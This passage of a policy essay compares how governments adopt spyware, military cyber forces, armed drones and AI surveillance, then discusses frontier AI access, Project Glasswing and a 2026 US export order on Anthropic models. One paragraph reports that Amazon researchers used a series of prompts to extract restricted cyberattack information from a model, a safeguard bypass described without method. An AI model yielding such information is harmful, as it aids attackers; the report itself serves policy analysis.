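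Depending on a spyware supplier may also put the buyer's own secrets at risk. Poland's previous government bought Pegasus from NSO Group. The spyware was then used against opposition leaders, and prosecutors have now charged nine people. In December 2026, Prime Minister Donald Tusk alleged that NSO itself had access to the data (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). The company has for years rejected such claims. If Tusk is right, a government that buys spyware because it can't build it may also be sharing its secrets with the seller.

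## What does the spread of military cyber forces show?

Military cyber forces have spread quickly, and a country is more likely to take its first steps towards one if its allies have already done so. Technical skill and professional armed forces also predict early progress, while the evidence on democracy is mixed. But most of this evidence is about founding a force or publishing a plan, and far fewer states carry out major operations than have founded a command.

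### Why governments have to build their own

*The Diffusion of Cyber Forces* (Blessing 2020) defines a cyber force as an active-duty military organisation with the ability and authority to direct computer network operations for strategic ends. These include protecting the military's own networks, secretly collecting information from an adversary's networks, and disrupting or destroying data and machines.

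Governments can buy spyware with training and updates included, but no vendor sells a complete cyber command. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) lists five things an effective cyber force needs: people, exploits, a toolset, infrastructure and an organisational structure. A government can buy some of the exploits and tools, but it still has to recruit skilled people, keep them from leaving for better-paid jobs, and decide who may authorise an attack. In adoption-capacity theory's terms, a working cyber force requires a lot of organisational capital, so building one should be a better test of state capacity than buying spyware.

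Founding a force on paper is much easier. Of 95 countries that had been victims of cyber operations, five had a military unit for such operations in 2000 and 63 had one in 2017, according to Craig's *Understanding the Proliferation of Cyber Capabilities*. These units spread faster than battleships, aircraft carriers or nuclear weapons did.

### Threats explain only some of it

The obvious explanation is that countries build cyber forces after being attacked. In Craig's data, countries created a unit in 19 of the 194 country-years with a known cyberattack in the previous three years (9.8%), and in 32 of the other 1,041 (3.1%).

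Countries created units at roughly three times the rate after a recent attack, but most units appeared without one. If the attacked countries had created units at the lower rate, they would have created about six instead of 19. Attacks account for at most about 13 of the 51 new units, or a quarter. Even that may be too high, because the rates aren't adjusted for size or wealth, and large, rich countries probably attract more attacks and would build units sooner anyway.

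Kostyuk (2024), in *Allies and diffusion of state military cybercapacity*, argues that alliances help explain the spread of military cyber forces, and that threats alone can't, since countries that face similar threats often respond differently. In Kostyuk's account, a weakly defended country endangers its allies as well as itself because their networks are connected. Allies that already have cyber capacity therefore help the others get started, for example through training programmes and workshops, and the others accept because starting alone would be harder.

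Some partners also want to make themselves worth defending. A country that neglects its networks may fear that its allies will abandon it in a conventional war. Kostyuk tested the argument on data about countries' first steps towards military cyber capacity between 2000 and 2018, and found robust evidence that allies play a role.

### Allies and national cybersecurity strategies

*Role of International Organizations and Formal Alliances in the Global Diffusion* (Kostyuk and Sidorova, 2024) examines an even earlier step, a country's adoption of its first national cybersecurity strategy. Seventeen countries had adopted one by the end of 2010, and 80 more did so over the next eight years. The sample covers 160 countries and 2,470 country-years.

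They used a Cox model, which compares the countries that have not yet adopted a strategy at a given time and estimates what makes some more likely to adopt one next. Because the model compares countries at the same point in time, the worldwide rush after 2010 doesn't by itself create an apparent effect of alliances. The results are hazard ratios. A ratio of 1.25 means the chance of adopting at any given moment is 25% higher, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. The table shows their fullest model.

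| Factor | Hazard ratio | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Internet users per head* | 1.95 | 1.36–2.80 |
| Democracy rather than autocracy | 1.94 | 1.20–3.12 |
| Strategies already adopted by allies* | 1.26 | 1.06–1.51 |
| Membership of international organisations* | 1.24 | 1.02–1.50 |
| Past cyberattacks* | 1.07 | 0.97–1.18 |
| Strategies of countries with the same language* | 0.99 | 0.88–1.11 |
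| Strategies of countries with a similar colonial past* | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |

*Effect of an increase of one standard deviation.

Kostyuk and Sidorova conclude that alliances and international organisations are the most plausible drivers of the spread. They treat democracy and internet use as background controls, yet both have larger ratios than the drivers they favour. The ratio for democracy measures the whole gap between democracies and autocracies, so it has to be converted to one standard deviation before it can be compared with the others. If about half of countries are democracies, one standard deviation is half of that gap, which gives a ratio of about 1.39 (the square root of 1.94). That is still above the 1.26 for allies, though the estimates are too imprecise to be sure which is larger.

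Given two countries, a version of the model with only democracy, internet use and past attacks correctly predicts which adopts first about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding allies, international organisations and cultural ties raises this to 71%. Alliances may well be a cause of adoption, but they add little to a forecast that already includes the other factors.

The strong result for internet use may partly reflect wealth or good administration. Kostyuk and Sidorova left income per head out of their main models because its correlation with internet use was 83%, and income per head is closely related to state capacity.

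The result for democracy may simply reflect the fact that democracies tend to publish more. The dataset relies mostly on documents from official government websites, so an autocracy with a secret strategy would count as having none.

### Professional armed forces

*How Does Military Professionalization Affect Cyber Capacity Development?* (Kirisci and Haskologlu, 2025) uses Kostyuk's data on whether a country gave its defence ministry a new cybersecurity duty in a given year, which is a more military outcome than a strategy document. It rates the professionalism of each country's armed forces using an index of spending per soldier, the number of military academies and the number of military journals. This index is closer to organisational capital than anything in a government effectiveness score.

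More professional armed forces were more likely to take on cyber duties. The predicted chance of doing so in a given year was 0.5% for a country scoring 0 on the professionalism index, 1.6% for one scoring 1, and 6.5% for one scoring 2. When Kirisci and Haskologlu tested journals, spending per soldier and academies separately, the first two each predicted new cyber duties, but academies did not. Large armed forces probably support more journals, so the index may partly measure size.

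Democracy made no significant difference to whether countries created military cyber forces, and richer countries were, if anything, less likely to create them. But the wealth result compares countries whose armed forces are equally professional, and one measure of professionalism is spending per soldier, which rich countries can afford more easily. The professionalism index therefore already includes some of the advantage of being rich.

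The democracy result is close to uninformative. In the main model, the estimate is compatible with anything from democracy cutting the odds of adoption to a quarter to multiplying them by 30. A rival's recent move into cyber capacity multiplied the odds by about 16, but the plausible range runs from under 2 to about 160.

The estimates are imprecise because the data are limited. The study nominally covers 2000 to 2018, but its measures of professionalism stop between 2005 and 2007, and the models use only 472 to 738 of the 2,526 country-years. The findings therefore mostly describe the earliest adopters. Kirisci and Haskologlu found no effect of belonging to international security organisations, but this doesn't contradict Kostyuk's argument about allies, because they didn't test whether a country's allies already had cyber capacity.

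### Science, wealth and the global south

Calderaro and Craig (2020), in *Transnational Governance of Cybersecurity*, asked why poorer countries are less prepared for cyberattacks. They used three indices of preparedness, based mostly on civilian measures such as cybercrime laws, emergency response teams, training and national strategies. They ran a linear regression for each index, with 142 countries in two of them and 114 in the third.

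Scientific output was the only factor that predicted preparedness on all three indices. Developed countries published an average of 1,127 scientific and technical articles per million people, compared with 11 in the least developed countries. In the model for the 2017 index, which runs from 0 to 1, that gap corresponds to a difference of about 0.24 points.

Income per head had no significant effect once the model included scientific output. Calderaro and Craig think wealth still matters because rich countries produce more science, which makes them better prepared, so adjusting for science hides most of wealth's effect.

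Calderaro and Craig report very little evidence that regime type matters. Their results support this on two of the indices, but on the 2017 index, autocracies scored significantly higher than similar democracies. The estimated difference between the two ends of the Polity scale was 0.14 points, more than half the size of the science gap. Kostyuk and Sidorova found the opposite for cyber strategies. Democracies may have published strategies earlier and autocracies caught up later, or democracies' advantage may come from their scientific output, which Calderaro and Craig adjusted for.

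The findings on threat also conflict. Calderaro and Craig found that countries with more international rivals were no better prepared. But Craig (2020), in *Capabilities and Conflict in the Cyber Domain*, a thesis covering 194 countries from 2000 to 2017, found that threats and rivalries motivated governments to build cyber capabilities, while programming skill and computer science knowledge enabled them to. The thesis includes military units among its outcomes, so both findings could be right if rivals give a country a reason to found a military unit but not to pass a cybercrime law.

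Makridis and Smeets (2019), in *Determinants of cyber readiness*, came closest to testing state capacity directly. They found that readiness was higher in countries that faced more threat or depended more on cyberspace, but not in those with more institutional capacity. The way they measured threat weakens this evidence against the capacity explanation. According to Calderaro and Craig, the indicator was an index of population, raw materials and military power, which is a poor measure of whether anyone is threatening the country. The result may only show that big powers are better prepared. Real GDP, one of the measures of capacity, also mostly measures size.

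None of these studies gives a clean comparison of state capacity and politics. Scientific output and internet use reflect a society's skills and wealth rather than the state's administration. Still, skill or professionalism predicts early cyber development in several of the studies, while the result for democracy depends on which outcome and sample a study uses.

### From a first force to a full one

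A cyber force can change structure after it is founded, so the date of adoption depends on which structures a researcher counts. Blessing's dataset follows cyber forces from 2000 to 2018 and sorts them into nine structures by how independent they are and whether each is a branch, a service or a joint command. The United States created its Cyber Command in 2010 and made it an independent combatant command in 2017. A researcher who counted only independent commands would date American adoption to 2017, although armed forces had been building cyber capabilities since the late 1980s.

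Blessing divides the process into five stages: pre-adoption, introduction, modification, expansion and full implementation. He studies them with a multistate survival model, which treats each move between stages as a separate event, whereas an ordinary survival model follows each country only until a single event, such as its first strategy. The multistate model uses only countries without a force to estimate what leads to a first one, and separately estimates what leads countries with a force to move from one stage to the next.

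Suppose, for example, that having capable allies doubles a country's yearly chance of founding a first force, from 5% to 10%, but doesn't change the 5% yearly chance of moving from a first force to a full one. After ten years, about 15% of the countries with capable allies will have a full force, compared with 9% of the others. A researcher who counted only full forces would conclude that allies help countries complete them, when allies only helped more countries start. A multistate model would estimate a large effect on the first move and none on the second.

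Blessing's own explanation is the size of the armed forces, which he argues makes some kinds of change easier and others harder. His case studies contrast step-by-step change in the large American military with the development of Estonia's small one. If he is right, two states with equal capacity and similar politics could follow different routes to a full cyber force.

### Having a command and being able to use it

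According to Smeets, more than 40 states had publicly set up a cyber command by May 2022, and at least a dozen more planned to. *Why States Struggle to Develop a Military Cyber-Force* (2022), a Carnegie Endowment event on Smeets's book, noted that only a few states carry out the most significant operations. In *No shortcuts*, a review of the book, Nakayama (2023) names the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as examples.

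A different count makes the gap look smaller. Help Net Security's *Offensive cyber power is spreading fast and changing global security* cites a Geneva Centre for Security Policy brief that found at least 40 states conducting cyberattacks by 2019, four times as many as in 2011. Both claims can be true, because knocking a website offline takes far less skill than getting into a well-defended military network and staying there. A government can also attack through its intelligence services or hired hackers without having a cyber command.

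Four of the five states Nakayama names are autocracies, but the public record is a poor basis for concluding that autocracies are more willing to use the cyber forces they have built. Cyber operations depend on secrecy, so the ones that become public may be the ones that went wrong, and the best operators may look inactive.

North Korea and Iran don't fit a simple capacity explanation well, since neither is rich. A determined government can probably build a good hacking force by concentrating its scarce talent on it, even if the rest of the state works badly. The alliance explanation also fits the two countries poorly, because they don't belong to anything like NATO. In a case study of Iran, Craig attributes the country's cyber build-up to technical skill and rivalry.

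Allies seem to help states set up a cyber force more than they help them run operations. The Atlantic Council says NATO helps its members build their own cyber capability but doesn't provide it, partly to prevent free riding. Smeets, in *Why NATO Countries Don’t Share Cyber Weapons*, warns that states trying to make their commands operational should not expect much help from allies. Allies have a good reason to hold back, because one careless user can expose a shared exploit and make it useless to everyone. The Atlantic Council attributes the Netherlands' strength to its education system and its network of technology companies, which allies can't supply through workshops.

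### Is an alliance a value, a resource or a supply channel?

If countries ally with governments that share their politics, the association between adoption and allies' strategies might reflect political values. Kostyuk and Sidorova's results give this explanation little support, because the association remains after adjusting for democracy. Sharing a language or a colonial past didn't speed up adoption, so adoption doesn't seem to spread simply through cultural similarity. But a yes-or-no measure of democracy is crude, and allies may share views on security that it doesn't capture.

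Alliances may also matter because a government with few experts can borrow some from its partners. On this interpretation, which is the closest to Kostyuk's, capacity still matters, but national measures of it miss the expertise that allies supply. Allies should then have the largest effect in low-capacity countries, which have the most to gain from help. A test would need to estimate that effect separately for low- and high-capacity countries, and separately for founding a force and for using it.

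The third possibility is that alliances determine which governments get training, intelligence and technology. Two equally capable governments with similar politics would then adopt cyber forces at different times because only one has a willing supplier. Access to frontier AI models could depend on alliances in the same way.

Ukraine's experience suggests that a country can get outside help with cyber defence without a formal alliance. When Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine had seven cybersecurity agencies and more practice against Russian cyberattacks than any other country, but it still needed outside help. Carnegie Endowment (2022) found that this help depended on commercial technology and cybersecurity companies as well as on Western governments. NATO CCDCOE's *Ukraine’s Cyber Defence Evolution* (2026), based on interviews and surveys with 39 people from 21 Ukrainian organisations, also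 examines the role of private companies and volunteers outside the state. Ukraine's own capacity mattered too, because its experienced people helped it use the outside support.

Estonia has been on both sides of such relationships. According to the Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Cyber security* page, the United States is its key foreign partner in the field, and Estonia works closely with Georgia and Ukraine, neither of which is in NATO. A dataset of formal treaties would include the American partnership but not the other two.

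## How do the four records compare, and do they carry over to frontier AI?

Armed drones, AI surveillance, spyware and military cyber forces have spread differently, and neither state capacity nor regime type predicts the adoption of all four well. The table compares what each technology requires and how well each factor predicts its adoption.

| | Armed drones | AI surveillance | Commercial spyware | Military cyber forces |
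|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can build it | Few states at first, now including Turkey and Iran | Companies in dozens of countries | Specialist companies and the most capable intelligence services | Each state has to assemble its own |
| Who can buy it | Almost any government since Turkey began exporting | Almost any government | Most governments, sometimes through resellers | Nobody can buy a complete force, only exploits and tools |
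| Cost of absorbing it | Moderate to high, though suppliers provide some training | Low to install, higher to use well | Low, because the seller trains staff and sends updates | High |
| Main use | War and counter-insurgency | Control and policing at home | Spying at home and abroad | Operations against foreign states |
| State capacity | Weak predictor of purchases, probably better for skilled use | Hardly tested, though most non-users are poor | Two opposite effects: money to buy, but less need to | Skills and professional forces predict early steps |
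| Regime type | No clear effect before 2011, strong in the 2010s, weaker since | Little effect on who has it, more on who buys from China | Autocracies lead modestly | Mixed results |
| Threat | Strong predictor | Unrest leads to purchases in China and probably elsewhere | Hardly tested | Mixed results |
| Suppliers | Explain much of the regime gap | So many that one refusal matters little | Others replace those that fail or refuse | Allies help states to start |

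### Does regime type matter only under certain conditions?

One hypothesis that could reconcile these results is that capacity predicts who can build a technology and use it well, while regime type predicts who has it, but only if the technology helps a government control its own people and a permissive seller exists.

The evidence on building security technology mostly fits the state capacity explanation. Technological capacity predicted which countries obtained the most sophisticated drones, and the governments that make their own phone-hacking tools include some of the most capable in the world. Iran and North Korea are exceptions, because they built strong hacking forces without being rich.

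The evidence on skilled use is thinner. Iraq's broken drones, Niger's untrained crews and Lahore's ineffective cameras all fit the hypothesis, but people noticed these cases because something had gone wrong. Nobody seems to have scored a large number of countries on how well they use any of the four technologies. *Democratization, state capacity and developmental correlates of international artificial intelligence trade*, one of the few studies to consider state capacity by name, looked at trade instead. It found that American high-technology exports clustered around fairly wealthy states with slightly weaker control of their territory, while Chinese exports clustered around poorer ones. This doesn't support capacity as a predictor of purchases, but it also doesn't show which states use the products well.

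The records give less support to the claim about regime type. Regime type made almost no difference to which countries had AI surveillance, even though the claim should hold best there, since police use the technology at home and governments of every kind can find a seller. The largest gap between regimes was in armed drones, which most people think of as weapons for fighting abroad.

However, armed drones are partly a domestic tool. Drone Wars UK's *Proliferation of armed drones continues apace resulting in numerous civilian casualties* counted 15 countries that had used large armed drones for strikes within their own borders, more than had used them against targets in other states. But bombing insurgents differs from watching dissidents, and elected governments also bomb insurgents.

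Supply explains the drone record better. According to ThePrint, an Indian news site, the study by Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann found that after China entered the market, non-democracies were over four times as likely as democracies to pursue armed drones and more than eight times as likely to acquire them. If both figures are right, non-democracies that pursued armed drones were about twice as likely to get them as democracies that did. Some of the fourfold gap in pursuit may also come from supply, because a government has little reason to pursue a weapon that nobody will sell to it.

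A better hypothesis is that regime type predicts who has a technology when the countries willing to sell it are acceptable to autocracies but not to democracies, or the reverse. That was true of armed drones in the 2010s, when China would sell them and democracies mostly avoided buying from China. It became less true when Turkey offered drones to both groups, and it was never true of AI surveillance. Governments' wish for domestic control still matters, but it mainly affects when they buy, as when Chinese police forces bought facial recognition after protests.

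This hypothesis came from looking at the four records, so its fit with them is weak evidence. Frontier AI will be a better test.

### Why the records may mislead

Democracies tend to be richer and better run than autocracies, which makes it hard to separate regime type from capacity. When two factors in a linear regression have a correlation of *r*, the margin of error on each is about 1/√(1 − *r*²) times as wide as it would be if they were uncorrelated. Kostyuk and Sidorova faced this problem with internet use and income per head, whose correlation was 0.83. At that level the margins are about 1.8 times as wide, and a study would need about three times as many countries to make up for it, but the world has only about 195.

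A weak predictor can also look strong when it overlaps with other factors. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) tested whether countries whose economies are more exposed to AI also use it more. Exposure alone had a coefficient of 204 in predicting the share of working-age people using generative AI. After adjusting for national income and the share of white-collar jobs, the coefficient fell to −12, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so exposure had mostly been a proxy for those two factors. A study that tests regime type without measuring capacity, or capacity without regime type, could likewise attribute the effect of one to the other.

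Secrecy distorts all four records, but not always in the same direction. Suppose half of democracies and half of autocracies use AI surveillance, and researchers find 90% of the democratic users but only 60% of the autocratic ones. The published rates would be 45% and 30%, so democracies would seem 1.5 times as likely to adopt. Spyware records probably make autocracies seem more likely to adopt than they are, because investigators find the software on the phones of journalists and activists, whom autocracies are more likely to target.

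The amount of investigation also changes over time. Feldstein's first spyware inventory, in December 2020, listed at least 65 governments, and the 2023 version listed 74. Feldstein and Kot say that wider scrutiny of the industry had since supplied more details about vendors and operations, so some of the nine extra governments may already have been customers in 2020 but gone undetected.

Sellers may also hide deals. American companies might keep quiet about selling surveillance technology to autocracies, which would make China's customers look unusually autocratic by comparison. Beraja and colleagues found that at least one such sale was public, because an American company had announced a deal with Kuwait in a press release. Their results also barely changed when they compared China with the rest of the world excluding the United States. This suggests that hidden American sales don't explain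 the results, but any purchases that both the buyer and the seller hid would still be missing from the data.

Most studies also measure state capacity with proxies that partly reflect size or wealth, and they usually record whether a government has a technology rather than how deeply it uses it. Most tests of the capacity explanation have therefore used poor measures and looked at the stage of adoption where the explanation predicts the least. These flaws are a reason to be cautious about the weak results, but they aren't evidence that better tests would support the explanation.

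### Significance is not prediction

A factor can be statistically significant and still be of little use to a forecaster, even if it is measured perfectly. An association is significant when chance alone would rarely produce one that strong. With enough data, a tiny association can pass this test.

In *The perils of policy by p-value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) took two of the most influential statistical models of why civil wars start and compared each variable's significance with how much it improved predictions. The two measures could differ so much that judging variables by significance was misleading. They argue that the field will struggle to get beyond broad statements about GDP per head and population until researchers routinely test their models on cases they did not use to build them.

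Alliances are similar in the cyber record. They were a significant predictor of national cybersecurity strategies but barely improved the model's accuracy.

### A fair contest between capacity and politics

A fair test would compare how well the two explanations forecast adoption. A researcher would fit three models to data from the early years of a technology's spread, one using only state capacity, one using only regime type and one using both. The researcher would then use each model to estimate the probability that each country without the technology would adopt it in the later years. The predictors would have to be measured before the forecast period. Otherwise, buying a surveillance system could lower a country's democracy score, and the lower score could then appear to have led to the purchase.

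The Brier score measures how good such forecasts are. It is the mean squared error of the probabilities:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the country adopts and 0 if it doesn't. If a model gives a country a 70% chance of adopting, the error is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the country adopts and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A lower average is better, and forecasting 50% for every country always scores 0.25.

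The invented example of 100 states, in which 72% of high-capacity states and 28% of low-capacity states adopted, gives these scores:

| Model | Forecasts | Brier score | Improvement on 50% for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same forecast for all | 50% | 0.250 | – |
| Regime only | Democracies 60%, autocracies 40% | 0.240 | 4% |
| Capacity only | High 72%, low 28% | 0.202 | 19% |
| Combined | 70%, 80%, 20% or 30%, depending on both | 0.200 | 20% |

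The capacity-only model assigns each high-capacity state a 0.72 probability of adopting, so the squared error is 0.28² for each of the 36 adopters and 0.72² for each of the 14 non-adopters, an average of 0.202. The average is the same for low-capacity states, where the numbers of adopters and non-adopters are reversed. Capacity predicts adoption much better than regime type does, and adding regime type to the capacity model barely improves its predictions.

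These scores are too high for every model, because each model was tested on the same states it was fitted to. The combined model's score is inflated most, since that model has the most freedom to fit chance patterns in the data. It could easily predict later adopters less accurately than a model that uses capacity alone.

A useful model also has to score better than a forecast that gives every country the average rate, because even an uninformative model can score well when events are rare. In the data that Kirisci and Haskologlu used, countries took their first step towards military cyber capacity in only 3.64% of country-years. A model that always forecast 0% would score 0.036, which looks excellent beside 0.200, even though the model treats every country the same.

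No published study appears to have tested whether state capacity or political values better predict adoption of any of the four technologies or of frontier AI. The closest work is *Predicting Proliferation* (2016), in which Kaplow and Gartzke compared theories of why countries seek nuclear weapons by how well each predicted cases outside the data used to fit it. They argue that this is also a good way to reconcile studies with conflicting findings, which are common in the research on surveillance and cyber forces.

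*The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024) offers a way to handle predictors whose effects change over time. It fits models to one window of years, tests them on other periods, then moves the window and repeats. The results suggest that the causes of nuclear proliferation have shifted since 1945. The same method would suit armed drones, where the effect of regime type seems to have changed twice in 15 years.

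Armed drones allow a crude version of the contest for regime type. It assumes that 90 democracies and 90 non-democracies had no armed drones at the start of 2011, and that 80 of each had none at the start of 2021. At least three democracies and at most 15 non-democracies acquired them between 2011 and 2019. A model fitted to those years using only regime type would forecast that about 3% of democracies and 17% of non-democracies would acquire armed drones, while a model that ignored regime type would forecast 10% for both groups. The next table scores both models against the 33 countries that have acquired armed drones since 2021, seven of which were close to the line between democracy and autocracy.

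| The seven countries near the line count as | Regime-only model | 10% for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Non-democracies | 0.165 | 0.175 |
| Democracies | 0.177 | 0.175 |

Regime type seemed to matter enormously in the 2010s, but it would have been little help in forecasting the next decade. Using the regime gap of the 2010s makes the later forecasts about 6% better or slightly worse, depending on how one classifies seven countries, including Kenya, Malaysia and Albania. The calculation is rough because the two periods differ in length and their data come from different sources. It also doesn't show whether capacity would have done better.

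Researchers could properly test whether state capacity or political values better predict which governments acquire drones. The CNAS dataset of drone transfers runs from 1995 to 2023, and the World Bank's capacity scores and V-Dem's regime classes cover most of that period. The same test would be harder for spyware, because researchers often know when a purchase was discovered but not when it happened.

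The comparison should include a third predictor: how quickly a government adopted earlier security technologies. Böhmelt and Bove found in *Forecasting military expenditure* that previous spending was among the factors that most improved forecasts of future spending, along with a country's institutions and economy. Likewise, governments that bought earlier security technologies quickly may also buy frontier AI quickly. If a country's record predicts adoption better than both capacity and regime type, forecasters should start with that record.

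### Renting, withdrawing and copying

An agency can rent a frontier model through a cloud service without owning the computers that run it or knowing how to train one. In this respect frontier AI is most like commercial spyware, whose makers supply the expertise and keep the product working. Renting should weaken the link between capacity and access, because a government with few experts can still sign up.

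Renting out a model also gives the supplier more control than a drone maker has after a sale. A government that fell out with Turkey could keep flying its TB2s until it ran short of parts or missiles, whereas the supplier of a rented model can end access at once. An agency that fears losing access may avoid building its work around the model, so supplier control could limit how deeply agencies use it even where access is easy.

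Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once a government has downloaded it. If a government can run such a model, suppliers that refuse to serve it for political reasons only leave it some distance behind the best models it could have rented. A lag of a few months will matter little, but if the lag is several years, access to frontier AI could divide governments as sharply as access to armed drones did in the 2010s.

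Running a model also takes more skill than renting one. Capacity should therefore matter most for governments that suppliers refuse to serve, since a capable one can run an open-weight model instead and a weak one may end up with nothing. A statistical model that treats capacity and regime type as separate influences would not capture this, so the combined model in a test on frontier AI should let the effect of capacity vary with whether suppliers will serve the government.

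### How hard frontier AI is to imitate

Governments might also try to build their own frontier models. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that weapons are now so complex that catching up with military leaders by copying them has become much harder, although many scholars have assumed that latecomers can do this cheaply. Germany managed to build battleships comparable to Britain's Dreadnought before the First World War, but a century later China was struggling to match American stealth fighters, despite globalisation and cyber espionage.

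This argument probably applies to training frontier models, which takes unpublished know-how and huge numbers of chips. If so, capacity will continue to predict who builds them, though a country's companies and engineers may matter more than its civil service.

It applies much less to using them. Someone who steals the plans for a stealth fighter still has to build the engine, the coatings and the factory. A copy of a model's parameters, by contrast, performs exactly like the original on suitable computers. But a copy doesn't include the next model, or the secure networks and trained staff an agency needs to use the current one.

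### A technology with many uses

General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, keep improving and have uses throughout an economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain most from these technologies by spreading them widely, which takes a large supply of ordinary engineers. In the late 19th century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States was better at training mechanical engineers and spreading new manufacturing methods, and it became the leading economic power.

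Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the idea to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023), using electricity as their main case. They argue that general-purpose technologies have broad but delayed effects on military power, and that the benefits go mainly to armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry.

If frontier AI follows this pattern, the best predictor of deep use may be the number of engineers an agency can hire or contract, which government effectiveness scores don't measure. Consistent with this, *The Jagged Global Economy* found that civilian AI adoption across countries largely follows income and the share of white-collar jobs. But civilian adoption is a poor guide to an intelligence service's use of AI, since a government can concentrate its few experts in one agency.

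The delay may also be shorter than it was for electricity, which required factories to replace machinery and change their layout. Many agencies already have the computers and networks to use a rented model. Frontier AI can write software and explain how to use it, so it could supply some of the engineering skill needed to adopt it.

Frontier AI's many uses make it harder to detect whether political values influence adoption. When a government buys facial recognition cameras for its streets, it has probably decided to watch its public spaces. But it may rent a frontier model to translate documents, find flaws in its own networks, plan supplies or read its critics' messages, and the contract may look the same in each case. Democracies and autocracies could therefore buy frontier AI at the same rate and use it very differently. Researchers will need to record what agencies use the models for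 to find out whether values matter.

Frontier AI also goes out of date faster than any of the four earlier technologies, so an agency has to keep replacing its models to remain an adopter. If developers release a better model every six months and an agency takes two years to approve and install one, its model will be four releases behind when staff start using it. Slow procurement alone could therefore keep an agency from using frontier models, even if it has plenty of money and a willing supplier, whereas with armed drones weak administration mattered mostly after the purchase.

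## Who decides which governments can obtain frontier AI?

The US government and a few American companies have the most say over which governments can use frontier AI. The most capable models are American, and customers rent access to them, so either the developer or Washington can cut a customer off. In 2026 Washington changed its policy on foreign access several times, and for a while even Britain lost early access to new models. Governments without access can, if they have the computers, run Chinese open-weight models, which are some months behind the American ones.

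### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers can exploit the same flaws that defenders want to fix, so Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners.

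Very few foreign governments could use the model at first. In May only about 40 American and British institutions had access, according to The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*. A representative of a Chinese think tank had asked Anthropic officials for access at a closed meeting in Singapore, and they refused. US officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to a New York Times report summarised in Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. So Anthropic had refused China access before the US government put any export control on the model.

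European governments had more success. Mythos had found flaws in systthat European banks and governments rely on, and The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU states demanded access. At the end of May, Anthropic agreed to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which was the first EU agency to get the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

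On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the original 50 or so in Project Glasswing. It chose organisations whose software many others depend on. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic did not name the countries, but the Financial Times named 15, which Durán lists in *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the UK. NATO also got access, and CPO Magazine reports that South Korea's internet security agency did too. Japan's digital minister welcomed the wider access for "like-minded nations", according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence*.

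### The June order

By then Anthropic had two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and fewer customers could use it.

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

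The order followed a warning from Amazon, whose chief executive told senior officials that its researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks out of Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

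Anthropic thought this was an overreaction. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told members of Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had assessed the risks itself, according to S&P Global.

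The legal basis for the letter to Anthropic was shaky. Commerce can privately tell a company that a particular export needs a licence, and Just Security notes that Commerce has often done so to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate regulation allows Commerce to require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

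Neither power clearly covers a model that stays on American servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't already have that authority. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using a country-specific rule to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide.

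Four members of Congress asked whether the Commerce Department had skipped the consultation and public notice that the law requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

Commerce began easing its restrictions before that case was decided. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). Four days later the department lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable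 5 export restrictions*).

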